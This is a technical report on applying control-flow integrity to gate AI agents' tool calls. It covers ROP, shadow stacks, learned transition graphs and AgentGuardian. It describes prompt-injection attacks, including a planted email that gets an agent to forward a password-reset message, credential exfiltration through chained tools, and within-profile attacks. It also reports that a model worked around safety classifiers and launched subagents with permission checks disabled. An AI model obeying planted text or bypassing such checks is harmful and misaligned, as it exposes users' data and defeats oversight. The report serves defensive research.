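# Applying control-flow integrity to the tool calls of AI agents

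## Code-reuse attacks, control-flow integrity and tool-using agents

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a security defense that checks, while a program runs, that every jump from one piece of code to another is one that the program's own code allows. Researchers developed it in the 2000s to defend against attackers who take over a program by corrupting its memory. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading email, searching the web or editing files. The model decides which tool to call next, and ordinary software carries out the call. An attacker can also take over an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads, if the model follows them.

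Researchers have proposed protecting agents somewhat as control-flow integrity (CFI) protects programs. A gate, meaning ordinary code outside the model, compares each proposed tool call with a graph of which call may follow which, and blocks calls that do not fit. The idea does not transfer directly. An analyst can work out most of a program's permitted jumps from its code before it runs, but an agent has no such code to analyze because the model chooses each step as it goes. Judging how much of the idea carries over requires knowing what CFI does for programs and which attacks led to it.

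### From injected code to reused code

C and C++ programs keep track of unfinished function calls on the stack, a region of memory that grows with each call and shrinks with each return. When one function calls another, the processor pushes the return address (the address of the instruction after the call) onto the stack. When the called function finishes, its return instruction pops that address, and the processor continues from there.

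The called function keeps its local variables on the same stack. Suppose one of them is a buffer with room for 64 characters, and the function copies a user's input into it without checking the length, which C permits. An attacker who sends 80 characters fills the buffer and overwrites the memory beyond it, including the return address. When the function finishes, it returns to an address the attacker chose.

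Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides such an attack into two tasks. The attacker must first divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what he wants. In the classic version, one overflow did both, because the input contained machine code and a new return address that pointed to it. Defenders targeted the second task by arranging memory so that no location was both writable and executable, a rule written as W⊕X. The PaX project built it for Linux, Microsoft added it to Windows XP, and AMD and Intel supported it with a processor setting for each page of memory. An attacker could still write code into the stack, but the processor would no longer run it.

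So attackers turned to code that was already in memory and executable. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes functions for making requests to the operating system. An attacker could arrange values on the stack to make the program return into one of these functions with arguments of his choice, and then into another. Defenders regarded this "return-into-libc" attack as limited because it could only run functions one after another, with no branching, and because the library's maintainers could remove the dangerous functions.

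Shacham introduced return-oriented programming (ROP) and showed that neither limit holds. ROP calls no functions. It uses fragments of two or three instructions that end in a return instruction. The attacker overwrites the stack with a list of fragment addresses, with data in between. The list is in effect a program, with the fragments as its instruction set. The first return pops the first address, and the processor runs the fragment it finds there. That fragment's return pops the next address, and so on. For example, a fragment that pops a value into a register and then returns will load whatever number the attacker placed next on the stack.

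These fragments can be instructions that no programmer wrote. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without gaps, so a processor that starts reading one byte late often finds different but valid instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "dress" inside "address". In one libc function, starting one byte late turns two instructions into four, the last of which is a return. Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable sequences in a single version of libc. A small subset was enough to load and store data, do arithmetic, branch and make system calls, and with those operations an attacker can compute anything. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later and fuller paper by Shacham and co-authors, extends the method to SPARC processors, whose instructions all have the same length. The attack therefore does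 not depend on variable-length instructions.

Every byte that the processor executes in such an attack was in memory beforehand as legitimate code. The attacker supplies data and an order.

### Checking each jump against a graph

CFI restricts the order in which a program's steps can run. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) described the method two years before Shacham's paper, when return-into-libc attacks were already familiar. An analysis of the source code or the finished binary first produces a control-flow graph, which shows the steps the program can take and the moves between them that its code allows. Checks added to the program then keep each run within that graph.

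Most jumps need no check while the program runs, because their destination is a constant in the code and the attacker cannot write to code. The others compute their destination at run time. A call through a function pointer reads it from a variable, and a return reads it from the stack, so an attacker who can change that data can redirect them.

Abadi and colleagues rewrote the machine code to check these computed jumps. They inserted a bit pattern, the ID, at each permitted destination and a comparison before each computed jump. The jump goes ahead only if the expected ID is at the destination. Their example is a function, `sort2`, that sorts two arrays by calling a general `sort` function twice, first with a pointer to a "less than" function and then with a pointer to a "greater than" function. The graph therefore has arrows from the call inside `sort` to both comparison functions, and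 both functions begin with the same ID, 17. If an attacker overwrites the pointer with an address in the middle of some library function, the check fails because 17 is not there, and the program aborts.

The paper is unusually explicit about the opponent. It assumes an attacker who can change all of the program's data memory at any moment. In the formal model, the state of a running program consists of its code memory M_c, data memory M_d, registers R and program counter pc (the address of the next instruction). An attacker's step, leaving registers aside, is

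(M_c | M_d, R, pc) → (M_c | M_d′, R, pc)

where M_d′ can be anything. The attacker can insert such a step between any two of the program's own. The full rule also lets him change most registers, though not the few that the checks use. Abadi and colleagues proved, for a simplified machine, that a program with correctly placed checks stays on its graph even so.

The proof rests on three assumptions. The IDs must occur nowhere else in the code, or the check could allow a jump to an unintended destination. The program must not be able to modify its own code, or an attacker could overwrite the check. The processor must not run data as code, or an attacker could write the right ID into data, put instructions after it and jump there. W⊕X ensures the last two, although it had failed to stop code reuse on its own.

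The graph is a weaker point, since it always allows somewhat more than the program needs. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) give an example in their survey *Control-Flow Integrity*. A function sets a pointer to `foo` and calls it in one branch, and sets the same pointer to `bar` and calls it in the other. Each call has one correct destination, but an analysis that matches functions by type puts `foo` and `bar` in one class and allows either at both places. A finer analysis fixes this case, but Burow and colleagues note that every known static method allows some unnecessary arrows. The 2005 implementation was much cruder and let any computed call go to any function whose address the program used anywhere.

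Even a crude graph stops many attacks. Abadi and colleagues built working exploits for a small function that computes a median. The exploits began by redirecting a pointer into the middle of an existing function, which any version of CFI forbids. They also adapted 18 published buffer-overflow tests to Windows, and CFI stopped every attack. The checks made standard benchmarks take 16% longer on average and 45% longer in the worst case. CFI does not stop an attack that stays on the graph, such as a malformed web address that makes a server launch a command shell through its ordinary code.

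### Two callers of one function, and the shadow stack

Burow and colleagues divide control transfers into forward edges, which take the program to a new location, as a call does, and backward edges, which take it back to an earlier one, as a return does. All the CFI mechanisms in their survey protect forward edges, but some don't protect backward edges.

Returns are harder to check because the correct destination depends on which call invoked the function. In the `sort2` example, `sort` can return to two places, one after each call. Both are legitimate destinations, so they share an ID (55 in the paper), and the check accepts either one regardless of which call invoked `sort`.

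Returning to the wrong place can be dangerous, though it may look harmless when both places are in the same sorting routine. Suppose a `login` function calls `read_line` to read a user name, and an `admin_console` function calls it to read a command and then executes that command. The graph needs a return arrow from `read_line` to each caller. An attacker at the login prompt sends an overlong user name that overwrites the return address with the location just after the call in `admin_console`. That location has a valid ID and the graph contains the arrow, so the check passes and the program runs the attacker's input as an administrator's command. A better analysis of the code would not help, because both arrows belong in the graph and the graph does not show which caller is waiting in a particular run.

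A shadow stack records that fact. On each call, the program saves the return address on both the ordinary stack and a second, protected stack, and on each return it compares the two copies. When `login` calls `read_line`, the shadow stack stores the address in `login`. After the overflow, the ordinary stack holds the address in `admin_console`, so the copies differ and the program stops. Abadi and colleagues' version took the return address directly from the protected stack, so it needed no check on returns.

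A shadow stack works only if attackers can't modify it. Abadi and colleagues kept theirs in a separate memory segment that only the added call and return code could access, and they relied on CFI to stop an attacker from jumping to a useful point in that code. CFI and the shadow stack together slowed the benchmarks by 21% on average. Earlier protected shadow stacks had slowed two of the same programs by between 729% and 1,900%. An error handler may abandon several unfinished calls at once, so that the top entry of the shadow stack no longer matches the return address the program is using. The usual remedy is to discard entries until one matches, and to stop the program only if none does.

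Abadi and colleagues also pointed out that a protected log of all control transfers allows stricter rules than matching returns to calls. For example, a policy could require that a program call one function at most as often as another, or that a call from `g` to `h` come immediately after a call from `f` to `g`. They thought such rules might prevent some "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. They did not pursue the idea because they considered the simplest form of CFI quite effective against outside attackers. For agents, these history rules may matter more than the basic check.

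### What compilers and processors enforce today

Both parts of the defense are now in routine use. For forward edges, the Clang compiler for C and C++ offers several CFI schemes, and Google has shipped Android with a kernel compiled under CFI since 2018. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, which dates from 2014, keeps a table of valid destinations and terminates a program if an indirect call leads anywhere else. The scheme is coarse because it allows any indirect call to reach any function in the table.

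Clang and the GNU compiler can protect returns in programs for 64-bit Arm processors by adding a shadow stack. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology implements a shadow stack in hardware. At every call, the processor stores a copy of the return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write, and it raises a fault if the two copies differ at the return. The technology also requires every permitted destination of an indirect jump to begin with a marker instruction. The whole program uses the same marker, so Intel's check on indirect jumps amounts to the single-ID variant that Abadi and colleagues described as the coarsest useful one.

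The LLVM project, which includes Clang, can also protect return addresses without keeping a second copy of them. The compiler takes any variable that the program reaches through a pointer and moves it from the stack to a separate region, so that an overflow has no return address next to it. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) describes this as practical and low in overhead, and argues that static analysis can make the overhead negligible.

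Burow and colleagues are clear that CFI does not repair memory errors, but limits what an attacker can do with the resulting corruption. Removing the errors would be better, but they report that the available methods were considered to add too much overhead. Similarly, people who put gates around language models cannot yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, so they limit what the model can do if it follows them.

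### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. What makes it an agent is a loop in the surrounding software:

1. The software gives the model its context, which is all the text the model works from: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model either writes a final answer or proposes a tool call, a structured request made of a tool name and arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a body.
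3. The software executes the call.
4. It adds the result to the context and starts again from the first step.

An agent's trace is the ordered list of tool calls it makes in one run. A gate sits after the model proposes a call and before the call runs.

An attacker can influence the agent at the fourth step. Tool results often contain text written by strangers, and the loop puts that text in the same context as the user's request. The model has learned to follow instructions in its context, and no mechanism as strict as a processor's memory protection separates the ones it should follow from the rest. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while doing a user's task.

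Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's unread mail, and the agent calls `read_inbox`. One message, from an unknown sender, ends by saying that the assistant must first forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address as a security check. If the model treats this instruction as part of its task, it next calls `forward_email` with the attacker's address as the recipient. The user still gets a good summary and may not notice that the email was forwarded.

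As in ROP, the attacker in this example supplies data and the order of the calls, and the victim's own functions carry out the attack. The attacker has not broken any software, the agent has good reasons to hold `forward_email`, and the call is well formed. The attack is still visible in the trace, because a request for a summary should lead to `read_inbox` and then an answer, with no forwarding in between.

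Researchers often test defenses against such attacks on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent 97 realistic tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel settings, and plants injections in the tool results. It checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Agent Security Bench, by Hanrong Zhang and colleagues, spans ten scenarios with more than 400 tools and also covers attacks through the user's prompt and the agent's stored memory.

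### How often injection works on current models

Models have quickly become better at ignoring planted instructions, and if they did so reliably, nobody would need a gate against such instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out, though laboratories often report the chance that at least one of several attempts works. Anthropic publishes such figures in its models' system cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported those for Claude Opus 5, whose card Anthropic issued in July.

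| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
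| Claude Fable 5 | Test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | not stated | 0% |

The autumn models continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also reports that Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9.

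The settings in the table differ too much to rank the results directly. In February, the same model's rate was 0% when it was writing code and 78.6% when it was operating a graphical interface, so a low rate for one kind of agent does not reliably predict the rate for another. The number of attempts also matters, since the rate in the graphical interface more than quadrupled between the first attempt and the two-hundredth.

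The result of zero successful attacks in browser use is impressive but leaves room for doubt. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 2%. They are not a random sample, because attackers adapt to whatever a laboratory has already tested. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even a 2.0% success rate would mean about 200 victims if an attacker could make 15 attempts on each of 10,000 users.

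Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because people give capable agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and that by May 2026 such access was routine. A gate limits the damage because it can block a forbidden call no matter how strongly planted text has influenced the model.

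The falling attack success rates weaken the case for gates in low-stakes work. A gate sometimes blocks a call that a legitimate task needs, and an agent that attackers rarely fool gains less protection in return. But a 2% success rate is still high when one wrong call could empty an account or take down a service.

CFI depends on code that the running program cannot rewrite, and a gate for tool calls likewise has to run where neither the agent nor any agent it starts can alter or disable it. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of the model found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, and very rare ones in which it launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's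 task.

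## Matching the parts of a program to the parts of an agent

To apply CFI to an agent, a designer has to decide what counts as a jump. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues) defines an agent's control flow as the order in which it executes its tools. On that definition, a jump is the move from one tool call to the next. The other parts of CFI also have counterparts in an agent, though some match more closely than others.

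| Program under CFI | Agent behind a gate | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The model, its context and the loop that runs its calls | Loose, because the model has no readable code |
| Computed jump | The model's choice of the next tool call | Close, but the model computes every move |
| Valid destination and its ID | A tool and its name in the registry | Close for names, poor for effects |
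| Return address | The user's unfinished task | Loose, because it exists only as text in the context |
| Control-flow graph | Allowed-transition graph | Close in form, but no compiler can derive it |
| Check before a jump | The gate | Close |
| Code memory | The gate, its policy, the tools' code and the model's weights | Close if the agent cannot edit them |
| Data memory, which the attacker can overwrite | The context, to which the attacker can add text | Partial, because the attacker writes less but the model may obey it |

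According to Li and colleagues, the model selects each tool based on the current context and the descriptions of the available tools. This resembles a call through a function pointer, because the destination depends on data that an attacker may have influenced. Most jumps in a program have constant destinations and need no check, but in a plain agent loop the model chooses every destination. Abadi and colleagues noted that the precision of CFI depends partly on how many edges in the control-flow graph enter and leave each choice point, and an agent loop has a single choice point with an edge to every tool.

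The return address is harder to match to part of an agent. When a tool finishes, ordinary software returns its result to the loop, so planted text cannot redirect the result, but it can change what the model does next. After an agent reads a malicious email, it should go back to summarizing the inbox, so the unfinished task corresponds to the return address. The only record of that task is in the context, alongside the attacker's text.

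An attacker can change less of an agent's context than of a program's memory in the CFI model, but each change can affect more. The attacker in Abadi and colleagues' model can replace all of data memory between any two instructions, while someone who plants text in an email can only add to the agent's context. However, corrupted data in a program affects only the instructions that use it, whereas a language model takes in its whole context before every choice. One planted sentence can therefore affect any later tool call, and nobody can reliably predict which sentences will work. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) avoids the need for such predictions by assuming an attacker who can make the agent propose any tool call, the counterpart of the arbitrary M_d′ in the CFI model. A guarantee that holds under this assumption holds for every language model, however easily attackers mislead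 it.

### Testing CFI's assumptions

Abadi and colleagues warned that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". Their proof assumes unique IDs, code that the program cannot modify, and data that the processor will not run as code.

Tool names are easy to keep unique because the gate looks up each proposed name in a registry, so an email that contains the string `send_email` does not create another tool. But a valid name guarantees less than a valid ID, which appears only at permitted destinations in fixed code. The effect of `send_email` depends heavily on the recipient, and a shell tool can perform almost any action under a single name. A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its name. grcwarlock's *agent-cfi*, an open-source tool for testing changes to agents, stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each tool's declared interface and reports any difference. The hash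 would not reveal new code behind an unchanged interface.

A valid tool name also doesn't show who chose it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a call to `repo.write_file`. The name may come from a trusted registry while the decision to use it came from text an attacker wrote, in which case the paper's gate treats the choice as the attacker's. CFI doesn't make this distinction. If an attacker switches the pointer in the `sort2` example from "less than" to "greater than", the check passes because both functions have the ID 17.

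The counterparts of unmodifiable code are the gate, its policy, the tools and the model. Planted text cannot alter any of these directly, but the agent might if it has access to the files that hold them. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) presents a defense against this called CompGuard, in which the Linux kernel refuses writes to system directories and to the scripts that Git runs automatically. CompGuard also verifies a hash of each tool's declared permissions before running the tool.

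Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that programs which generate or load code while running fit this assumption poorly, but most software of the time declared its libraries in advance. Agents fit it less well, because many coding agents load tools when a task requires them and routinely write and run scripts.

CFI also relies on a few registers that the attacker cannot modify. The added code copies a destination into one of them before checking it, so the attacker cannot change the address between the check and the jump. A gate must likewise prevent a tool call from changing between the check and its execution. Santos-Grueiro's gate does this by converting each proposed call into a standard record and tying every authorization to that record.

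### Why a model cannot mark data as non-executable

The rule against running data as code has no counterpart inside the model. A processor will not run a page of memory marked as data. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes its output from all of them. Markers can show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the two kinds of text differently.

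*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a family of attacks on systems that carry commands and data in one channel. In SQL injection, text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. Developers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This works because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no grammar that separates the two. "Please forward this to Anna" can be a request to the agent or a line in an email that the agent is summarizing. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

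Training can still make a model less likely to follow planted text. Abadi and colleagues considered a similar protection for programs. If the IDs were random and secret, CFI would usually work even on a processor that ran data as code, because an attacker would have to guess the right ID. They rejected this version because a lucky, persistent or knowledgeable attacker would still get through. Defenses inside or around the model have had the same weakness. Narisetty and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defenses, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who knew the defense and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

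Outside the model, code and data remain separate. The gate runs only registered tools and does not interpret the text of an email, so an attacker cannot create a new destination by describing one. But a gate that checks only the order of calls guarantees less than CFI does, even with a perfect graph. Under CFI, a program with corrupted data still executes the programmer's instructions between checked jumps, whereas a model misled by planted text may write whatever arguments and answers the attacker requested between tool calls.

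### Where the graph can come from

Abadi and colleagues derived their graph from a program's machine code. A compiler could analyze an agent's loop in the same way, but the loop has a single instruction that runs whatever tool the model names. The resulting graph would have an arrow from every tool to every tool, including itself (225 arrows for an agent with 15 tools), so it would allow any sequence of tool calls.

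The rest of the agent's behavior comes from the model's weights. These are fixed, but nobody can work out from them which sequences of calls the model might produce. An analysis of a C program leaves out jumps into the middle of a library function, because no line of the code makes such a jump. But a model that sometimes obeys planted instructions can produce the attacker's sequence of calls, so even a perfect analysis of the model would give a graph that includes that sequence and therefore allows the attack.

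The right graph also depends on what the user asked for. An agent should forward an email if the user asked it to, but not if the user only wanted a summary. A program can use one graph for every run, but a general assistant needs a different one for each kind of task.

Some agents do have source code for their control flow. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows that developers wire together in advance with frameworks such as LangGraph. Models do the work inside each step, but the program determines how the steps connect, so the paper's analyzer, APSIS, can extract the graph from the source code before anything runs. In one example, a research workflow, the `verify` step always hands control back to `analyze`, and the graph shows that there is no exit from this loop. The example is based on an incident in which a runaway loop led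 to a $47,000 bill.

On a benchmark of 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, APSIS found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its reports were correct. Chen and colleagues were looking for design mistakes, but a gate could use the same kind of graph against attackers. The graph would not be enough by itself. About three quarters of the 783 workflow bugs they collected could not be detected from the graph's shape because they depended on how the steps behaved, as when two steps running at once overwrite each other's results. And if a step lets a model choose among several tools, the workflow graph does not show the order in which the model will use them.

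Such workflows are in the minority. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) classifies about 60% of 70 agent systems as plain agent loops, 10% as state machines and 5% as graph or flow orchestration. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which ordinary code enforces the workflow's rules while the model's judgments shape the graph of calls during the run. A gate could rely on those rules, but it could not load a complete graph before the run.

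An agent without source code can still fit the definition of CFI, because Abadi and colleagues allowed the control-flow graph to come from profiling (recording a program's runs) or from an explicit security policy. Designers of gates can use either method, but the likely errors differ from those of code analysis. A cautious analysis of code allows some moves the program never needs but rarely forbids one it needs. A graph built from recorded runs can lack a legitimate route that did not occur in them, and a policy can lack one that its author did not foresee. Gates are therefore more likely than CFI to block legitimate work.

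### Rival uses of the comparison with ROP

grcwarlock writes that "Prompt injection is the ROP of AI agents." In this account, planted instructions push an agent into calls it should not make, such as a shell command when it should only be reading, and these calls appear as new arrows in its graph. Dang draws the comparison differently. Dang's system, Praetor, blocks calls that do not fit a graph learned from recorded runs, and Dang likens ROP to the attacks that Praetor may miss. These are within-profile attacks, which do harm using only the calls and transitions that the gate allows. One example of what Dang calls "Tool-Call ROP" is an attacker who makes an agent read support tickets a hundred times to extract information.

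The two uses are incompatible, because a check against the graph can catch the attacks that grcwarlock describes but not Dang's. The original ROP leaves the graph because its fragments often begin in the middle of a function, where no legitimate jump leads. *Return-Oriented Programming* recommends CFI because CFI can provably prevent such hijacking. Dang's attacks are more like those that Abadi and colleagues excluded from their guarantee, such as the malformed web address that launches a shell. A chain of reused code could also stay within a very permissive graph, but that is not what made ROP a new threat.

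grcwarlock's use is therefore closer to the original, although it merges two stages of the attack. Shacham separated diverting a program from controlling what it does afterwards, and ROP belongs to the second stage. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, which is a better match because both divert the victim. The counterpart of ROP is then the chain of legitimate tool calls that follows.

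Shah and Kathrotia compare chains of tool calls to return-oriented programming (ROP). In their example, one tool checks configuration files and writes a report to a temporary file, while another posts a summary file to a team's web address. The checker has no network access, and the notifier has no permission to read credentials. An agent can still send a project's passwords to an outsider by running the checker and then running the notifier on the checker's report. Five scanners that inspect tools one at a time detected none of the tools in their attack chains. W⊕X fails against ROP for a similar reason, since each piece of code is legitimate on its own.

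These chains resemble a return-into-libc attack more closely than ROP, because a tool call runs a whole function from the beginning with arguments that the attacker may have chosen. ROP uses fragments of functions, which must supply the branching and arithmetic, whereas an agent's model can do the reasoning between calls. *Return-Oriented Programming* objects to calling every attack that reuses existing code ROP, and credits the basic idea of such reuse to a 1997 exploit by a researcher known as Solar Designer.

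A graph of tool calls stops only the prompt injections whose calls leave the graph. If a task normally ends with an email to a customer, an attacker can change what the email says without leaving the graph. Readers who learn that prompt injection is ROP, and that CFI provably stops ROP, may wrongly conclude that the graph stops prompt injection in general. Dang's usage avoids that mistake, but it names the attacks that a graph cannot stop after one that CFI was good at stopping, so "within-profile attack" is a clearer term.

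agent-cfi also differs from CFI in when it checks. It compares test runs of a proposed software change with a stored graph, and grcwarlock states that it does not operate while the agent is in use. It can warn developers that an agent's behavior has changed, but it cannot block a call during an attack the way CFI blocks a jump.

### The threat model

Researchers who design gates mostly assume similar attackers. Santos-Grueiro's attacker can write issue reports, documentation, logs, web pages, stored memories and messages from other agents, but cannot change the policy, the user's stated objective, the model's weights, the software that runs the agent or its privileged tools. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the system's design, including its defenses, and can keep revising the attack.

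Dang assumes a less knowledgeable attacker, who in one version of the threat model does not have the graph and in another has seen some of the recorded runs used to build it. It is safer to assume the attacker knows more. Abadi and colleagues criticized defenses that depend on secret values because the values may not remain secret, and their own guarantee does not require hiding the graph.

From here on, this report assumes an attacker who knows the graph, can write content that the agent reads and can try repeatedly, but cannot alter the policy, the gate or the model. This leaves out malicious tools, users tricked into pasting hostile text into their requests, and attackers who tamper with the recorded runs used to build a graph. Malicious tools are a serious omission. Li and colleagues built tools presented, for example, as preparing the input for a popular search tool, and agents ran them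 during ordinary tasks. This kind of hijacking worked against at least 75% of the 66 real tools they tested.

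## Learning the allowed-transition graph from recorded runs

If no source code fixes the order of an agent's tool calls, a designer can record the agent's runs and allow only the sequences that occurred. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried this on Unix programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), nine years before CFI. They profiled the programs by their system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. A program can do little damage without system calls, much as an agent can do little without tool calls.

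### Profiling Unix programs by their system calls

The method slides a short window along each recorded run and stores in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. In the paper's example, the run is `open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close` and the window covers each call and the next three. The database records, for example, that `read` can come one place after `open` and that `mmap` can come two places after `open`. To judge a new run, the software counts the pairs that are not in the database. A run of L calls with a window that extends k calls ahead contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here. If the fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`, four of the 18 pairs are new, a mismatch rate of 22%.

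The main test was on sendmail, a mail server with several documented security holes. The team sent it 112 artificial messages that exercised as many of its normal functions as possible. These runs made more than 1.5 million system calls but produced only about 1,500 database entries with a window of six calls. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Three attacks on sendmail and one on the printing program lpr all caused mismatches, at rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with a window of 11 calls. The team had built the database from sendmail's normal runs, so those runs caused no mismatches and the experiment did not measure false alarms.

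Forrest and colleagues attributed the regularity of system calls to the way people write programs, because most code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code, so the regularity of its tool calls has to be measured rather than assumed. Forrest and colleagues also only counted mismatches, whereas a gate blocks the first unfamiliar call.

Their method ignores the arguments of each call, and they expected it to miss attacks that leave the order of calls unchanged. Other researchers later made two criticisms that also apply to agents: that it raises many false alarms, and that it misses mimicry attacks, in which the attacker imitates a normal sequence.

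### Joining the halves of two legitimate tasks

Suppose a designer has recorded two runs of a customer-support agent:

- `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`
- `read_db`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket`

The simplest graph has one node per tool and an arrow for each pair of consecutive calls in the recorded runs. Here the arrows run from `read_ticket` and `read_db` to `write_summary`, and from there to `send_email` and `close_ticket`. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a customer record, and the agent reads the record with `read_db`, then follows the instructions by calling `write_summary` and `send_email`. Every step has an arrow, so the gate lets the agent email a summary of the database, even though neither recorded run did this. The graph allows the start of one run to be followed by the end of the other because both runs include `write_summary`. CFI without a shadow stack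 has the same weakness, since it can allow a function to return to the wrong caller.

If each state also records the preceding call, the graph has two states for `write_summary`. Only the state that follows `read_ticket` has an arrow to `send_email`, so the gate blocks the spliced sequence.

The finer graph also blocks `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket`, the correct sequence for a ticket that needs no reply. The simple graph accepts both unrecorded sequences, and the finer graph rejects both. Nothing in the two recordings shows that one is dangerous and the other harmless. This is an old problem in learning theory. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method can in general identify the correct set of sequences from positive examples alone, however many it has.

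Cho and colleagues measured how regular agents are by learning adjacent-pair graphs from twelve public datasets of agent runs, in areas such as software repair, web browsing and customer service. The graphs have between 7 and 43 states, one for each kind of step plus a starting state. Knowing the previous step removed between 51% and 68% of the uncertainty about the next one, so the agents were fairly regular on these tasks.

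The graphs covered at least 99.7% of the steps, on average, in runs held back from training. A gate needs higher coverage because one blocked call can ruin a task. If 0.3% of steps were missing from the graph and these were spread randomly across runs, about 14% of 50-step runs would contain at least one.

The graphs also rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, but attackers don't shuffle steps at random. When the researchers removed a single step, the graphs rejected between 61% and 98% of runs, depending on the dataset, and the missing step might be an approval. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an attack made only of familiar pairs of steps can pass, as the spliced sequence does.

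### AgentGuardian and its twenty violations

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, combine a learned graph with learned limits on what each tool may receive. Their system builds its policy in stages and then enforces it:

1. During a staging period, users give the agent only valid requests while a logging tool records the model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. Operators can discard rare or odd inputs.
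2. The software builds the graph, drawing an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run.
3. It converts each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers that represent the tool, its input, its result and the model's stated reasoning, along with measurements such as the time of day and the processing time. It then groups similar calls into clusters.
4. For each cluster, it notes the range of every measurement and looks for beginnings and endings that the text inputs share. It turns these into regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and a language model condenses them into a short list.
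5. In use, a call must follow an allowed path and satisfy the rule of at least one cluster for that tool. Otherwise the system raises an alert and tells the model about the violation, and in serious cases it can stop the agent.

One resulting policy lets a research agent use its file-reading tool only between 07:33 and 20:25, and only on text files in two folders. In one of the folders, the file name must also begin with "ai" and end with "-2025". Such rules are easy for a person to read and correct. The method derives them literally from the recordings, so the permitted hours start at the time of the earliest recorded call and end at the time of the latest.

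The paper is ambiguous about how much history the graph keeps. Its formal definition uses adjacent pairs, which would let the spliced support task through. But its example of a stored policy lists the full sequences of tools that may precede each call, which would block the task.

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 harmless requests for staging and kept 40 harmless requests and 10 violations for the test. The system caught 18 of the 20 violations, including all 10 in the research assistant. It wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless requests, or 10%. Half of the rejected requests had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest departed from the recorded workflows.

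Another six harmless requests failed because the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian flagged those errors, and the paper reasonably counts them separately from false rejections. In total, 14 of the 80 harmless requests failed.

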